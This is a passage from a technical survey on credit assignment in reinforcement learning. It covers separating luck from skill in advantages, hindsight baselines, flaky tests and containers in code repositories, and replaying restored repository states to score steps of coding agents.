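Everything in the brackets cancels except V(s_end) − V(s₁). The agent can earn nothing after the attempt ends, so V(s_end) is 0, and

R(τ) = V(s₁) + Σ A(sₜ, aₜ)

In the failed repair, for example, the eight advantages add up to −0.25. Adding them to the starting value of 0.25 gives the return of 0.

The formula holds for each trajectory, not just on average. It also holds when a different policy produced the trajectory, as long as V and A both refer to the policy the trainer wants to evaluate. So in a deterministic environment, attempts by an older version of the agent can still help estimate the current version's advantages.

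### Nature as a second player

When the next state is random, the agent's action only sets the odds. Its advantage has to use the average value of the states that could follow:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ] − V(sₜ)

The trajectory contains only the state that did follow, whose value is usually above or below that average. The values along the trajectory no longer cancel unless another term makes up the difference:

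B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(s′) | sₜ, aₜ]

A and B together equal rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which cancels as before. The return is now

R(τ) = V(s₁) + Σ A(sₜ, aₜ) + Σ B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

With discounting, the advantage of step t carries a factor of γᵗ⁻¹ and the luck term that follows it a factor of γᵗ.

To interpret B, Pan and Schölkopf treat nature as a second player, as game theorists do with dice and shuffled cards. The agent moves first, and the state and its chosen action form nature's position. Nature then picks the next state according to the fixed probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which act as its policy. The position is worth E[V(s′)] before nature's move and V(s′) after it. The difference is nature's advantage, defined the same way as the agent's, and it equals B.

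The luck term, like the agent's advantage, averages to zero. Its average is taken over all the states that could follow an action. The size of the term depends on the agent as well as the environment, because V is the return expected under the current policy. For example, a failed download lowers the expected return much more for an agent that gives up than for one that tries again.

The sum A + B is also the temporal-difference error of a perfect critic, so even a perfect critic credits an action with the luck of the transition after it.

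### A choice between two servers

Suppose an agent needs a software library to finish its task and can download it from either of two servers. Option A works 80% of the time and option B 20%. The policy picks each half the time, and the task succeeds if the download does, so the starting value is 0.5. Choosing A raises the chance of success to 0.8, an advantage of +0.3, and choosing B has an advantage of −0.3. The four possible attempts break down as follows:

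| Choice | Result | Frequency | Starting value | Advantage | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 40% | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1 |
| A | Failure | 10% | 0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B | Success | 10% | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 1 |
| B | Failure | 40% | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose server A or server B, and its task succeeds 80% of the time on A and 20% of the time on B. Success returns 1 and failure returns 0, so the average return is 0.5. Choosing A has an advantage of +0.3, but one time in five it is followed by failure, and a trainer that subtracts the average return then gives that choice −0.5. If the agent tries each server once, A does better 64% of the time, the two tie 32% of the time, and B does better 4% of the time.

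If A always worked and B never did, the advantages would be +0.5 and −0.5 and the luck term would be zero, so one attempt with each server would be enough to tell which is better.

In the table, luck accounts for 64% of the variance in returns. Because both terms average zero, their variances add up to that of the return. The advantages contribute 0.3² = 0.09 and luck contributes 0.16, for a total of 0.25.

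Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured a similar share for a 2-billion-parameter language model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office. Each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an error or out-of-date data. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib drew eight schedules of faults and ran the agent eight times under each. Differences between the schedules explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward before training and 44% to 53% after. Sakib chose the mix of faults to make luck matter, so these figures are not typical of tool use in general.

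The remaining variance includes cases in which a fault ruins one attempt but another under the same schedule recovers from it, so it is not all skill. The luck term B can include part of this interaction, so by Pan and Schölkopf's definition, luck's share would be at least as large as Sakib's figures.

Leaving out the luck term can make training worse. Pan and Schölkopf tested this on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with agents that learned from stored attempts by earlier policies. Agents that estimated both A and B did about as well as agents that assumed B was zero in the deterministic games, but did better in the stochastic ones. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) repeated the comparison on 47 full Atari games, where setting B to zero cut the average score from 2.79 to 1.75. Not all of that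 loss is due to chance events, because this version of the formula also counts surprises from facts hidden from the agent as luck. The games themselves are deterministic, but the test setup sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random.

### What determinism does not remove

At the same success rate, returns of 0 and 1 vary as much in a deterministic environment as in a stochastic one. If an agent succeeds half the time, their variance is 0.25 in both. In the server example, making the environment deterministic would increase the variance due to the agent's choices from 0.09 to the full 0.25. This makes credit assignment easy when an attempt contains only one choice, but with many choices, a single return still combines all their effects.

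The policy also adds randomness, because it samples each action from a probability distribution. After the correct edit at step 5, the agent in the date-parsing task succeeds 80% of the time, even though every command in the repository has a fixed result. The other 20% of attempts fail because the agent samples a bad action later, such as the needless edit at step 6. These later mistakes add noise to the credit for step 5, just as a server outage would. A trainer that uses only final returns therefore finds the same 20% failure rate for the correct edit as for server A.

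However, the trainer can handle this kind of noise more easily. It can compute the probability of every action from the policy and make the agent repeat recorded actions, but it usually doesn't have the probabilities of the environment's chance events. Pan and Schölkopf had to train a separate model of the environment to estimate B, and they name this as the main limitation of their method.

In a deterministic environment, the agent's choices explain all the variation in returns between attempts from the same starting state. *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) shows that subtracting the exact advantage of every action from the return leaves V(s₁), which is the same for all of those attempts. The exact advantages aren't known during training, so practical methods can only approximate this subtraction.

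The experiments used a ring of eight states in which a random policy earned +0.25 or −0.25 at each step, depending only on the action. When the rewards were deterministic, the exact advantages explained all the variance. When the environment withheld 20% of the rewards at random, a fifth of the variance remained unexplained. In a third version, the agent had a 25% chance of staying where it was at each step. This made the transitions random, but the luck term was still zero because every state had the same value.

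Randomness matters for credit only where it changes the chance of success. For example, a command that creates a temporary file with a random name is not strictly deterministic, but it adds no luck if nothing depends on the name.

The random pauses even made temporal-difference learning more accurate. Without them, all eight samples from a given state led to the same later state, so they shared any error in that state's estimated value. The pauses spread the samples over several states, so some of the errors averaged out.

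What the advantage measures also depends on how the policy samples actions. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrates this with a task in which the first action chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, one final action always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, while on the luck branch a coin toss decides the reward whatever the agent does. A policy that acts at random succeeds half the time on either branch, so the first action has an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues argue that the first action should get more credit for a success on the skill branch than for one on the luck branch, because the agent could control the result there. They criticise the advantage for not measuring what an action would be worth if the agent chose differently at other steps.

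An advantage of zero is correct for the next policy update, though, because an agent that makes its final choice at random gains nothing by entering the skill branch. Once the agent has learned to make that choice correctly, the branch has a value of 1, the starting value is 0.75, and entering the branch has an advantage of +0.25. Learning is delayed because the agent has to learn the last step before it can learn the value of the first. This delay also occurs in deterministic environments, and it can occur at many points in a long task.

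### Using hindsight to remove luck

After an attempt, a trainer may know things the agent could not have known when it acted. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) uses this information to improve the baseline. In its example, Alice plays soccer with a stranger, Megan. Alice plays badly, but Megan is very good and they win. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and Alice expected an even game, the ordinary baseline is 0 and all her actions get a credit of +1. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill would be close to +1, so Alice's mistakes would get almost no credit.

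Earlier, the proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged required that it not depend on the attempt in question. Mesnard and colleagues relax this condition. Let Φ be information from later in the attempt. A baseline V(s, Φ) is safe if Φ is independent of the action, given the state in which the agent took it. Knowing Φ then tells the trainer nothing new about which action the agent chose, so P(a | s, Φ) = π(a | s), and the baseline's contribution is

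V(s, Φ) · Σₐ P(a | s, Φ) ∇log π(a | s) = V(s, Φ) · Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = 0

They also prove that the average squared credit is no larger with this baseline than with the ordinary one.

In the server example, suppose that both servers work on 20% of days, only A works on 60%, and neither works on the remaining 20%. This gives the same success rates of 80% and 20%. The kind of day does not depend on the agent's choice, so a trainer that learns it afterwards can use it in the baseline:

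| Day | Baseline | Credit for choosing A | Credit for choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A works | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neither works | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing A now gets no blame on days when neither server works. The average credit for choosing A is 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.3, which equals its advantage, and the average squared credit falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

This separation fails if Φ reveals the agent's choice. If Φ included the name of the server, the baseline would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The credit for A would be +0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure, which averages to zero. The credit for B would also average to zero. The baseline would have removed the effect of the choice, leaving only luck in the credit. Mesnard and colleagues compare the result to learned helplessness, because training proceeds as if chance controlled everything.

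The method learns Φ from the rest of the trajectory. One network computes Φ, which helps to predict the return, and a second predicts the action from Φ. Training penalises the first network whenever the second predicts the action better than the policy's own probabilities would allow.

One test of the hindsight method used a task in which an agent can pick up a key in one room, collects ten apples in the next, and earns a reward of 1 if it can then open a door. In the harder version, the value of an apple is set at random to either 1 or 10 for the whole attempt. The apples can therefore change the return by 90, while the key changes it by 1. A standard critic-based method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, and the hindsight method reached that rate much sooner. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task.

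Correcting for luck can also hurt performance when luck plays little role. In a simpler task with adjustable reward noise, the hindsight method's performance barely dropped as the noise increased, but the method performed worse when the noise was very low. The learned information was not perfectly independent of the action, so the method attributed some results of the agent's actions to chance.

The approach can in principle also reduce noise from the policy. Mesnard and colleagues point out that an agent's later actions count as chance when the trainer is crediting an earlier one. In the repair, however, the actions after step 5 depend on the agent's edit at step 5, so only the part of their randomness that is independent of that edit could safely go into the baseline.

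### Imitating successful attempts

Luck causes a more lasting error when a trainer keeps only the attempts that went well and teaches the model to imitate them. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a choice of three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives a reward of 1 half the time, but its losses the rest of the time bring its average to −2.5. The third is another gamble that loses on average. The training data come from a policy that chooses each action a third of the time.

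Among the attempts that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the second action and won. A model that imitates these attempts copies the same proportions, and its average return is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

The model targets a return of 1, which it could get every time, but its average return is negative. Even with unlimited data, it would learn the proportions exactly and still gamble a third of the time, because selecting only winning episodes removes every case in which the same gamble lost.

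The policy gradient does not have this problem because it also uses the failures. In the server example, A's average credit is +0.3 and B's is −0.3. Imitating only the successes would produce a policy that chooses A 80% of the time and succeeds in 68% of attempts, compared with 80% for always choosing A. If the agent can collect new attempts after each round of imitation, the odds in favour of A rise from 4:1 after the first round to 16:1 after the second, and keep growing. The error remains if the trainer has only a fixed set of old attempts. If A always worked and B never did, every success would have used A, and one round would be enough.

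Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate the trajectories that reached a goal will reach it every time if, and only if, selecting those trajectories leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. This means that, given the states and actions so far, each next state must be as likely among the selected trajectories as among all trajectories. Selecting the winning gambles breaks this condition because it raises the chance of winning from one half to one. In a deterministic environment, the states and actions so far determine the next state, so any goal satisfies the condition, and an agent can repeat a success by repeating its actions.

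ESPER corrects for luck by changing the label that the model learns to aim for. It sorts trajectories into groups such that knowing the group helps to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's next state. It then labels each trajectory with its group's average return, so a bad gamble gets the same low label whether it wins or loses. The sorting depends on a learned model of the environment and may fail where the environment is hard to predict.

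In the gambling task, ESPER earned the full 1.0, while Decision Transformer, a model that chooses actions to match a requested return, averaged −0.02. In a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer 0.57. Training Decision Transformer on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% did not improve its play. The two methods scored about the same on most of nine simulated robot tasks with deterministic physics. Without luck, ESPER can put each trajectory in its own group, so the group's average return is that trajectory's return.

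## What is deterministic in a code repository

In the failed repair, every action had exactly one possible result. People who call code repositories deterministic often also mean that a trainer can return the repository to an earlier state, that the trainer can see everything in it, or that the test suite always gives the same patch the same score. A well-prepared repository has all four properties. Other environments have only some of them, and credit assignment methods differ in which ones they need.

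### Four properties that usually occur together

An environment is deterministic in the strict sense if the same action in the same state always has the same result. It is restorable if a trainer can save its full state and later resume from there. It is inspectable if the trainer can read the whole state and so check whether two states are the same. Its verdict is stable if the verifier always gives the same score to the same final result.

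The agent sees only the output of its commands, but the trainer runs the machine and can inspect the rest of the machine's state.

Three cases show how these properties differ. In the first, a program runs a dice game and records the seed of its random number generator, which fixes the whole sequence of rolls. The game is random because the same bet can win or lose, but a trainer who restores the generator gets the same rolls again. The agent can't see the next roll, so the value of a bet is an average over possible rolls, even if one counts the generator as part of the state and calls the game deterministic.

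In the second case, an agent makes bookings on a remote server. The server's responses are perfectly predictable, but the trainer doesn't control the server and can't undo a booking. Restoring a saved copy of the agent's own machine doesn't undo it either. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, can save and restore an agent's processes, messages and stored objects, but it leaves outside services in whatever state they are in at the time of the restore.

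The third case is a repository with one flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. Edits and searches have fixed results and the trainer can restore every file, but the score of a correct patch varies. If the test fails at random in 10% of runs, every chance of success shrinks by a tenth, so the advantage of the correct edit at step 5 falls from +0.35 to +0.315 and the ranking of actions stays the same. The main harm is noise, because two branches that both end in a correct patch get different scores 18% of the time, and a trainer that compares them will credit one branch for luck.

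| Environment | Same action, same result | Trainer can restore the state | Trainer can inspect the state | Stable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice game with a recorded seed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remote server that the trainer can't reset | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Repository with one flaky test | Yes, apart from that test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repository with stable tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

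### What restoring a state makes possible

For measuring the effect of an action, the ability to restore a state matters more than determinism. Zhang gives the conditions in a short proposition. Let a be the action the agent took, a′ an alternative drawn from a declared set of options, and ρ the protocol for everything that follows: which policy continues, for how many steps, how the verifier scores the result and how the trainer handles chance events. The effect of the action is

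Δ = E[ R(after a) − R(after a′) | same restored state, same protocol ρ ]

If the trainer restores the same state before each of the two actions and both branches follow ρ, the average difference in return is an unbiased estimate of Δ, because the branches differ systematically only in the action.

The estimate applies only to the declared comparison. If the alternative is whatever the policy usually does, Δ is the advantage, which was −0.60 for the needless edit at step 6. If the alternative is to run the full test suite, which would probably do better than the policy's usual choice, the same edit gets a larger penalty. A different time limit or a better policy would also change Δ.

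The proposition does not require a deterministic environment, so the dice game qualifies, though the booking server does not. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains coding agents by replaying steps from restored repositories, uses the same idea to define a "forkable" sandbox, in which any fixed sequence of actions must have the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original. The results have to be identical only if the environment is deterministic.

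In a random environment, the trainer has to decide whether the two branches share their chance events. Suppose one bet wins on a roll of 1 to 4 and another on a roll of 1 or 2, so their chances of winning differ by 1/3. If each branch has its own roll, the measured difference has a variance of 0.44. If both branches use the same roll, the variance falls to 0.22, because a low roll helps both bets. But if the second bet wins on 5 or 6 instead, sharing the roll raises the variance to 0.89. The average difference is 1/3 in all three cases, as Zhang's result implies, provided that the trainer draws new rolls for each pair of branches. Replaying one recorded roll would measure the difference between the bets for that roll alone.

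With a deterministic repository, the trainer does not have to make this choice, and the comparisons have no luck term. The policy still samples its later actions, so comparing one pair of branches gives a noisy measurement.

### Why feeding back the text is weaker

VinePPO returns to an earlier point by feeding the model the text up to that point, but this does not restore an agent's files. Suppose a trainer wants to test an alternative to the needless edit at step 6 and feeds the model the first five steps of the failed repair. The model continues as if the edit had never happened, but the files still contain it, so the other test still fails and almost any alternative would look as bad as the edit.

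Old transcripts have a related weakness, and collecting more of them does not cure it. Zhang proves this with a small construction, which a build cache can illustrate. Half the time the cache on a machine is stale. The transcript never mentions it, but the engineer at the keyboard can tell, and rebuilds the project exactly when the cache is stale. Every attempt succeeds. Two explanations fit these records equally well:

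| | Stale cache, no rebuild | Fresh cache, rebuild | Average effect of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding is necessary when the cache is stale | Fails | Succeeds | +½ |
| Rebuilding is harmful when the cache is fresh | Succeeds | Fails | −½ |

The engineer never tried either combination in the table, so we can't tell from the transcripts even whether rebuilding helps or hurts. A trainer who can restore the machine with its cache can find out by running both.

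Feeding text back into a model is imprecise even when there are no files to restore. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured this on school mathematics problems. Its main experiment cut a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions at tokens where the model had nearly chosen a different one, then estimated the credit for the choice from four continuations with each of the two tokens. Two passes resumed the model's saved internal state with identical requests and random seeds, but still disagreed about whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 15.1% of cases. A third pass fed the text back in and disagreed with the first in 33.8% of cases.

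The differences come from rounding, which varies with the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order depends on how the software batches requests and on whether it processes the text all at once or token by token. When Matteson switched to routines that keep this order fixed, all three passes agreed exactly.

The error is tolerable for many purposes. Most changes were between zero and a small credit, only 3.9% of cases changed sign, and the errors roughly averaged out. A method such as VinePPO, which averages over many steps, should lose little. The error matters more for methods that pick out a few decisive tokens. With fed-back text, the tokens that passed a threshold overlapped with the original selection by 0.68 (1 means identical sets), compared with 0.84 for a second pass from the saved state.

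Full agents vary between runs too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by three models at SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of repair tasks. The success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores varied even at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token. Rounding probably contributed, although the environment may also have varied.

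### How often real tests are flaky

Li and colleagues checked whether each training task's test results were stable by running its official solution three times in separate sandboxes, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order. They discarded any task whose outcomes differed, which removed 6.8% of the candidates from SWE-Gym and 9.4% of those from SWE-rebench, two public collections of repair tasks.

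Most of the 166 rejected SWE-Gym tasks had tests that depended on the order of items in a set, on hash randomisation or on implicit time-zone conversion. The first two both arise because Python arranges the members of a set by a number computed from each member, called a hash, and by default computes the hashes of text strings differently every time it starts. A test that expects a particular order can then pass in one run and fail in the next. Li and colleagues also list network state, file-system races and thread scheduling as sources of randomness in such tasks.

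The filter shows that one patch gets a stable verdict. Li and colleagues make the larger assumption that, in every task that passes, each action has a single result. But an agent's patch may run code that the official solution never touches, and the commands the agent runs while working may start background jobs whose timing varies.

Three runs also miss a lot. If a test fails at random with a fixed probability, the chance that all runs agree, so that the test looks stable, is:

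| Test fails in | 3 runs agree | 50 runs agree | 170 runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 25% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 10% of runs | 73% | 0.5% | Almost never |
| 1% of runs | 97% | 61% | 18% |
| 0.1% of runs | 99.7% | 95% | 84% |

Three runs is nevertheless a common choice. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) also uses three, and *SWE-Bench++* (2025) checks three builds of each environment as well as three runs of the reference solution. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues ran the tests 50 times in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They traced most of the remaining instability to calls to external services and to floating-point error.

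A single test that fails once in a thousand runs spoils only one return in a thousand, so a trainer can usually ignore it. But rare failures add up across a suite because a verifier requires every test to pass. If each of 1,000 tests fails independently once in 10,000 runs, about one in ten runs of the suite fails. Finding such tests takes a lot of computation. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) ran the tests of 23 releases of one quantum computing library 10,000 times each, which took about 70 years of processor time.

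Estimates of how many tests are flaky vary widely. Gruber and colleagues found 7,571 flaky tests among 876,186 in open-source Python projects (0.9%), while Google has reported that 16% of its tests show some flakiness (both cited in Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026, *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects*). Part of the gap may arise because a company that runs its tests constantly sees more of their rare failures. Gruber and colleagues estimated that it takes about 170 runs to be 95% confident that a passing test is not flaky.

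The results of 59% of the flaky Python tests depended on the order they ran in. A verifier that always runs the same tests in the same order would not produce this variation. By shuffling the tests, Li and colleagues may therefore have discarded some tasks that an ordinary verifier would have graded consistently.

*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined about 4.9 million runs of whole builds, which compile and test a project after a change, from 1,960 Java projects. Developers had rerun 52,610 of these builds for reasons other than a required approval, and 67.7% of the reruns exposed a job that both passed and failed on the same code. This rate does not apply to builds in general, because developers rerun the builds they already suspect. At least 0.7% of all builds were flaky in this way, and the true share may be higher because nobody reran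 most of the others. Just over half of the projects had at least one flaky build.

Whether a test is flaky depends on the machine as well as the code. One test in the sample of Leal and colleagues sleeps for a second, then checks that the measured time is within 10 milliseconds of a second. It passed all 100 runs on an idle machine and failed 6 of 100 on a busy one. Of 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had recorded as flaky, fewer than half were flaky on new hardware, even after 100 ordinary runs and 100 under heavy load. A trainer who screens tasks on a quiet machine and then runs hundreds of sandboxes side by side may therefore see failures that the screening missed. *daVinci-Env* (2026), a pipeline for building such tasks, guards against this by giving each container four dedicated processor cores and fixed limits on memory and storage.

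### Containers and pinned packages

Much of this variation disappears when the trainer fixes the environment. Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests*, ran the tests of 116 projects on three operating systems and three versions of the language runtime, ten times in each combination. In 65 projects, some failures depended on the operating system, the runtime version or the browser. Only five projects had failures from other causes, such as a slow database.

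Trainers usually keep the environment constant with a container, an isolated set of files and processes that starts from a stored image. The image holds the operating system's files, the installed packages and the repository. Trainers also pin packages, recording exact versions so that later installations use the same code. Li and colleagues sent every installation through a private mirror with frozen copies of the packages. For the few tasks whose tests contact websites, they recorded the responses once and replayed them during training. The order in which the file system lists files still varied somewhat, and they treated this variation as noise in the reward.

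Other pipelines run tests without network access. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), an image can download what it needs while it is being built, but the tests run offline on a fresh copy of the repository. The training system in *Sandman* (2026) applies the agent's finished patch in a second sandbox made from the same image, so background processes or stray files from the attempt can't affect the grade.

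A stored image is much more reliable than the Dockerfile, the recipe for building it. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, studied 2,000 public repositories with Dockerfiles. Only 56% produced an image, and only 2.7% of those produced exactly the same image twice. Changes to the build setup raised the 2.7% to 21.3%. Many of the differences came from timestamps, logs and leftover caches, which seldom affect a test, but some came from packages without a pinned version, which can affect one.

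In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how much verdicts change when patches are graded again. They took 1,929 graded patches for SWE-bench Verified from the archive of a self-improving coding agent and regraded each one six times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of a processor. Only two patches, both for the same task, got inconsistent verdicts with four processors. Another 23 got the same verdict in all six runs, but it differed from the archived one. Nine of these changes involved tests that fetch a web page, which the new containers could not reach, and seven reflected a revised list of required tests. The other seven had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. When they rebuilt the images, 16 verdicts (0.8%) changed.

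Verdicts on these tasks are therefore very stable between runs and somewhat less stable across months and machines. The sample is biased towards stability because it covers only three repositories, from a benchmark that people had already checked.

Freezing the packages can also make a verdict consistently wrong. Ding and colleagues tested an offline store that held only the packages the official solution needs. On tasks chosen because their solutions change a package version, it rejected 6 of 15 correct patches. All 6 passed once their own packages were available. In a broader sample, an ordinary offline setting rejected none of the 59 patches it could have affected.

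The infrastructure used to run a repository can add far more randomness than the repository's tests. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) found that about 16% of a sample of the coding model's early training attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. In the worst cases, a single failure left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps, and the trainer then scored the attempt as if the agent had caused the result. Overfull disks also caused timeouts that invalidated 6% to 7% of attempts, until better storage management brought the share below 1%. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded roughly 27% of all trials from an analysis of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of infrastructure errors. Discarding such trials keeps them from counting as the agent's mistakes, but only if the trainer can detect that the infrastructure was at fault.

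## Measuring one step by restoring the repository

Li and colleagues' method, Counterfactual Rollout Replay, uses comparisons made from a restored repository to assign credit in training. Unlike GiGPO and GraphGPO, it does not depend on two attempts reaching the same state by chance, which is rare in a repository. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 coding attempts with existing checkpoints. Only 2 attempts matched a checkpoint's full history, and 91 matched a checkpoint's files.

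### Replaying a step with a different action

The method works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task, as in GRPO.
2. In each attempt, the trainer picks up to four steps where the agent was uncertain and the action could matter.
3. For each of these steps, the trainer restores the repository to its state just before the step and has the agent take a different action. The agent then continues until it submits its work or reaches the limit of 50 steps.
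4. The verifier scores this branch, τ̃ₜ. The credit for the original step is the difference between the two returns:

Âₜ = R(τ) − R(τ̃ₜ)

All other steps keep their GRPO credit. The model learns only from the original attempts, and the branches serve only to score them.

To pick the steps, the trainer computes

score(t) = Hₜ · (1 + 0.6 · type(aₜ))

where Hₜ measures how evenly the policy spread its probability over the possible tokens of the tool call. The type is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a selected test, 0.75 for a shell command such as a search, and 1 for an edit. At equal uncertainty, an edit therefore scores 1.6 times as high as a read. Steps with very low uncertainty are not eligible, because the agent has no plausible alternative there.

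Suppose the agent makes the needless edit one time in ten when it reaches step 6. It succeeds 80% of the time from that state overall and 20% of the time after the needless edit, so it succeeds about 87% of the time after other actions. The original attempt failed, so the credit for step 6 is 0 − 1 = −1 if the branch succeeds (87% of the time) and 0 if the branch fails. GRPO gives the same edit a credit of −0.25.

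Suppose the agent makes the correct edit at step 5 half the time and succeeds in only 10% of attempts after a different edit. If the original attempt failed, the branch usually fails too, so the credit is usually 0 − 0 = 0. This avoids most of the negative credit that GRPO gives the correct edit, but the edit gets positive credit only in attempts that succeed.

Li and colleagues describe a similar case from training. An agent fixed a validation bug but made a typo in an error message, and a test that checked the message failed. In the branch, the agent made a slightly different edit with the right message and passed, so the faulty edit got −1.

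### What the difference estimates

For a step fixed in advance, the average credit is

E[Âₜ] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − E[Q(sₜ, ãₜ)]

where ãₜ is the alternative action. This is not quite the advantage, because the alternative is never the original action. If the branch draws the other actions in their usual proportions, and the policy takes the original action with probability p, the difference equals the advantage divided by 1 − p. The needless edit gets −0.60 / 0.9 = −0.67 on average, and the correct edit gets +0.35 / 0.5 = +0.70. The sign is always right, but the method exaggerates the effect of common actions.

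In practice the trainer picks the steps after seeing the whole attempt, which changes what it optimises. Suppose an agent in trouble makes many uncertain edits late in an attempt. Those edits would take up the four places, so the trainer would test step 6 mainly in attempts that went well afterwards, and the edit at step 6 would look better than it is. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule weights the training objective this way and that they have not proved that training converges.

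A single branch is also a noisy measurement. The difference for step 6 averages −0.67 over many attempts, but its standard deviation is about 0.53. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 28 pairs of attempts and branches. GRPO subtracts the mean of eight returns, which varies much less than the return of one branch. If X is the return of the original attempt, Y that of the branch and Ȳ the GRPO group mean, replay has the lower variance only when

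Cov(X, Y) > ½ [Var(Y) − Var(Ȳ)] + Cov(X, Ȳ)

The original attempt and its branch therefore have to succeed or fail together often enough. If all returns have the same variance and the eight attempts are independent, the correlation between X and Y must exceed 9/16, or about 0.56. That is plausible late in an attempt, when some states nearly always lead to success and others almost never do. Early on, when most states still have similar chances of success, replay is likely to add noise.

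During training, the average covariance among similar steps rose from 0.044 to 0.128. For returns of 0 and 1, the condition for replay to reduce variance can require a covariance of up to 0.14, so these figures do not show that it did, and Li and colleagues do not claim this. But noise matters only relative to the signal, and the ratio of the average credit to its spread was about twice as high as with GRPO.

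### What replay achieved

Li and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on 3,472 repair tasks. Each method collected 24,000 attempts, not counting branches, and the results are averages over three training runs. SWE-TRACE, one of the methods they compared, uses a learned model to score steps against a rubric.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Live | SWE-rebench | H100 GPU-hours |
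|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.4% | 31.1% | 27.9% | 188 |
| SWE-TRACE | 39.1% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 233 |
| Replay | 41.7% | 35.9% | 32.6% | 321 |

Replay used 71% more computing time than GRPO, so the researchers also ran both methods for 40 hours on the same eight GPUs. GRPO completed 37,824 attempts in that time and reached 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 5 points below replay. Replay had reached 37.2% after ten hours.

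The extra branches could have helped just by finding more successful attempts to learn from. To test this, Li and colleagues ran a control called Search-Select, which used the same kind of branches but trained with ordinary GRPO, replacing the original attempt with a branch whenever the branch did better. With 48 GPU-hours per run, Search-Select scored 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for replay. Using the branches to assign credit therefore helped more than using them only to find better attempts.

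Choosing steps by both uncertainty and type of action worked better than using either alone. The combined rule picked the agent's first contact with a file in the official patch 41% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Testing one step per attempt raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 2.2 points, testing four by 5.3, and testing sixteen by 5.6. In single runs with 48 GPU-hours, one branch at each of four steps scored 36.2% and four branches at a single step scored 35.0%, so measuring several steps roughly seems more useful than measuring one precisely.

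None of these comparisons includes the control that Zhou and colleagues proposed, which moves the measured credits to other steps. Replay credit of +1 or −1 is often larger in magnitude than GRPO credit, so part of the gain could come from larger updates.

The types of failure suggest that replay helps most with harmful edits. Attempts that fixed the reported bug but failed another test, as in the date-parsing example, fell from about 25% of all tasks with GRPO to 14% with replay. Failures from editing the wrong place hardly changed, at 22% and 23%. However, the classifier could not assign a type to the failures on about 11% of tasks after replay training, compared with none after GRPO, so some of the drop in harmful edits may be due to how failures were labeled.

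### Having a judge choose what to test

An agent's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which steps matter, because the agent can be unsure between two equally good searches and confident about an edit that makes the attempt fail. ProVer, the method from *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead uses a language model to choose which steps to measure. The model compares one successful attempt with the failed attempts at the same task and proposes a segment of up to four consecutive steps that may explain the difference. The trainer then restores the states before and after this segment and runs eight continuations from each. As in VinePPO, the change in success rate estimates the advantage, here for the whole segment. The trainer adds the estimate to the GRPO credit of those steps if it is positive and otherwise ignores the proposal.

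For the correct edit in a successful repair, the estimate would average +0.35 with a standard error of 0.23. ProVer would not test the needless edit in the failed repair, because it searches only successful attempts for good steps. The calculation, like VinePPO's, also credits the segment with any luck during it.

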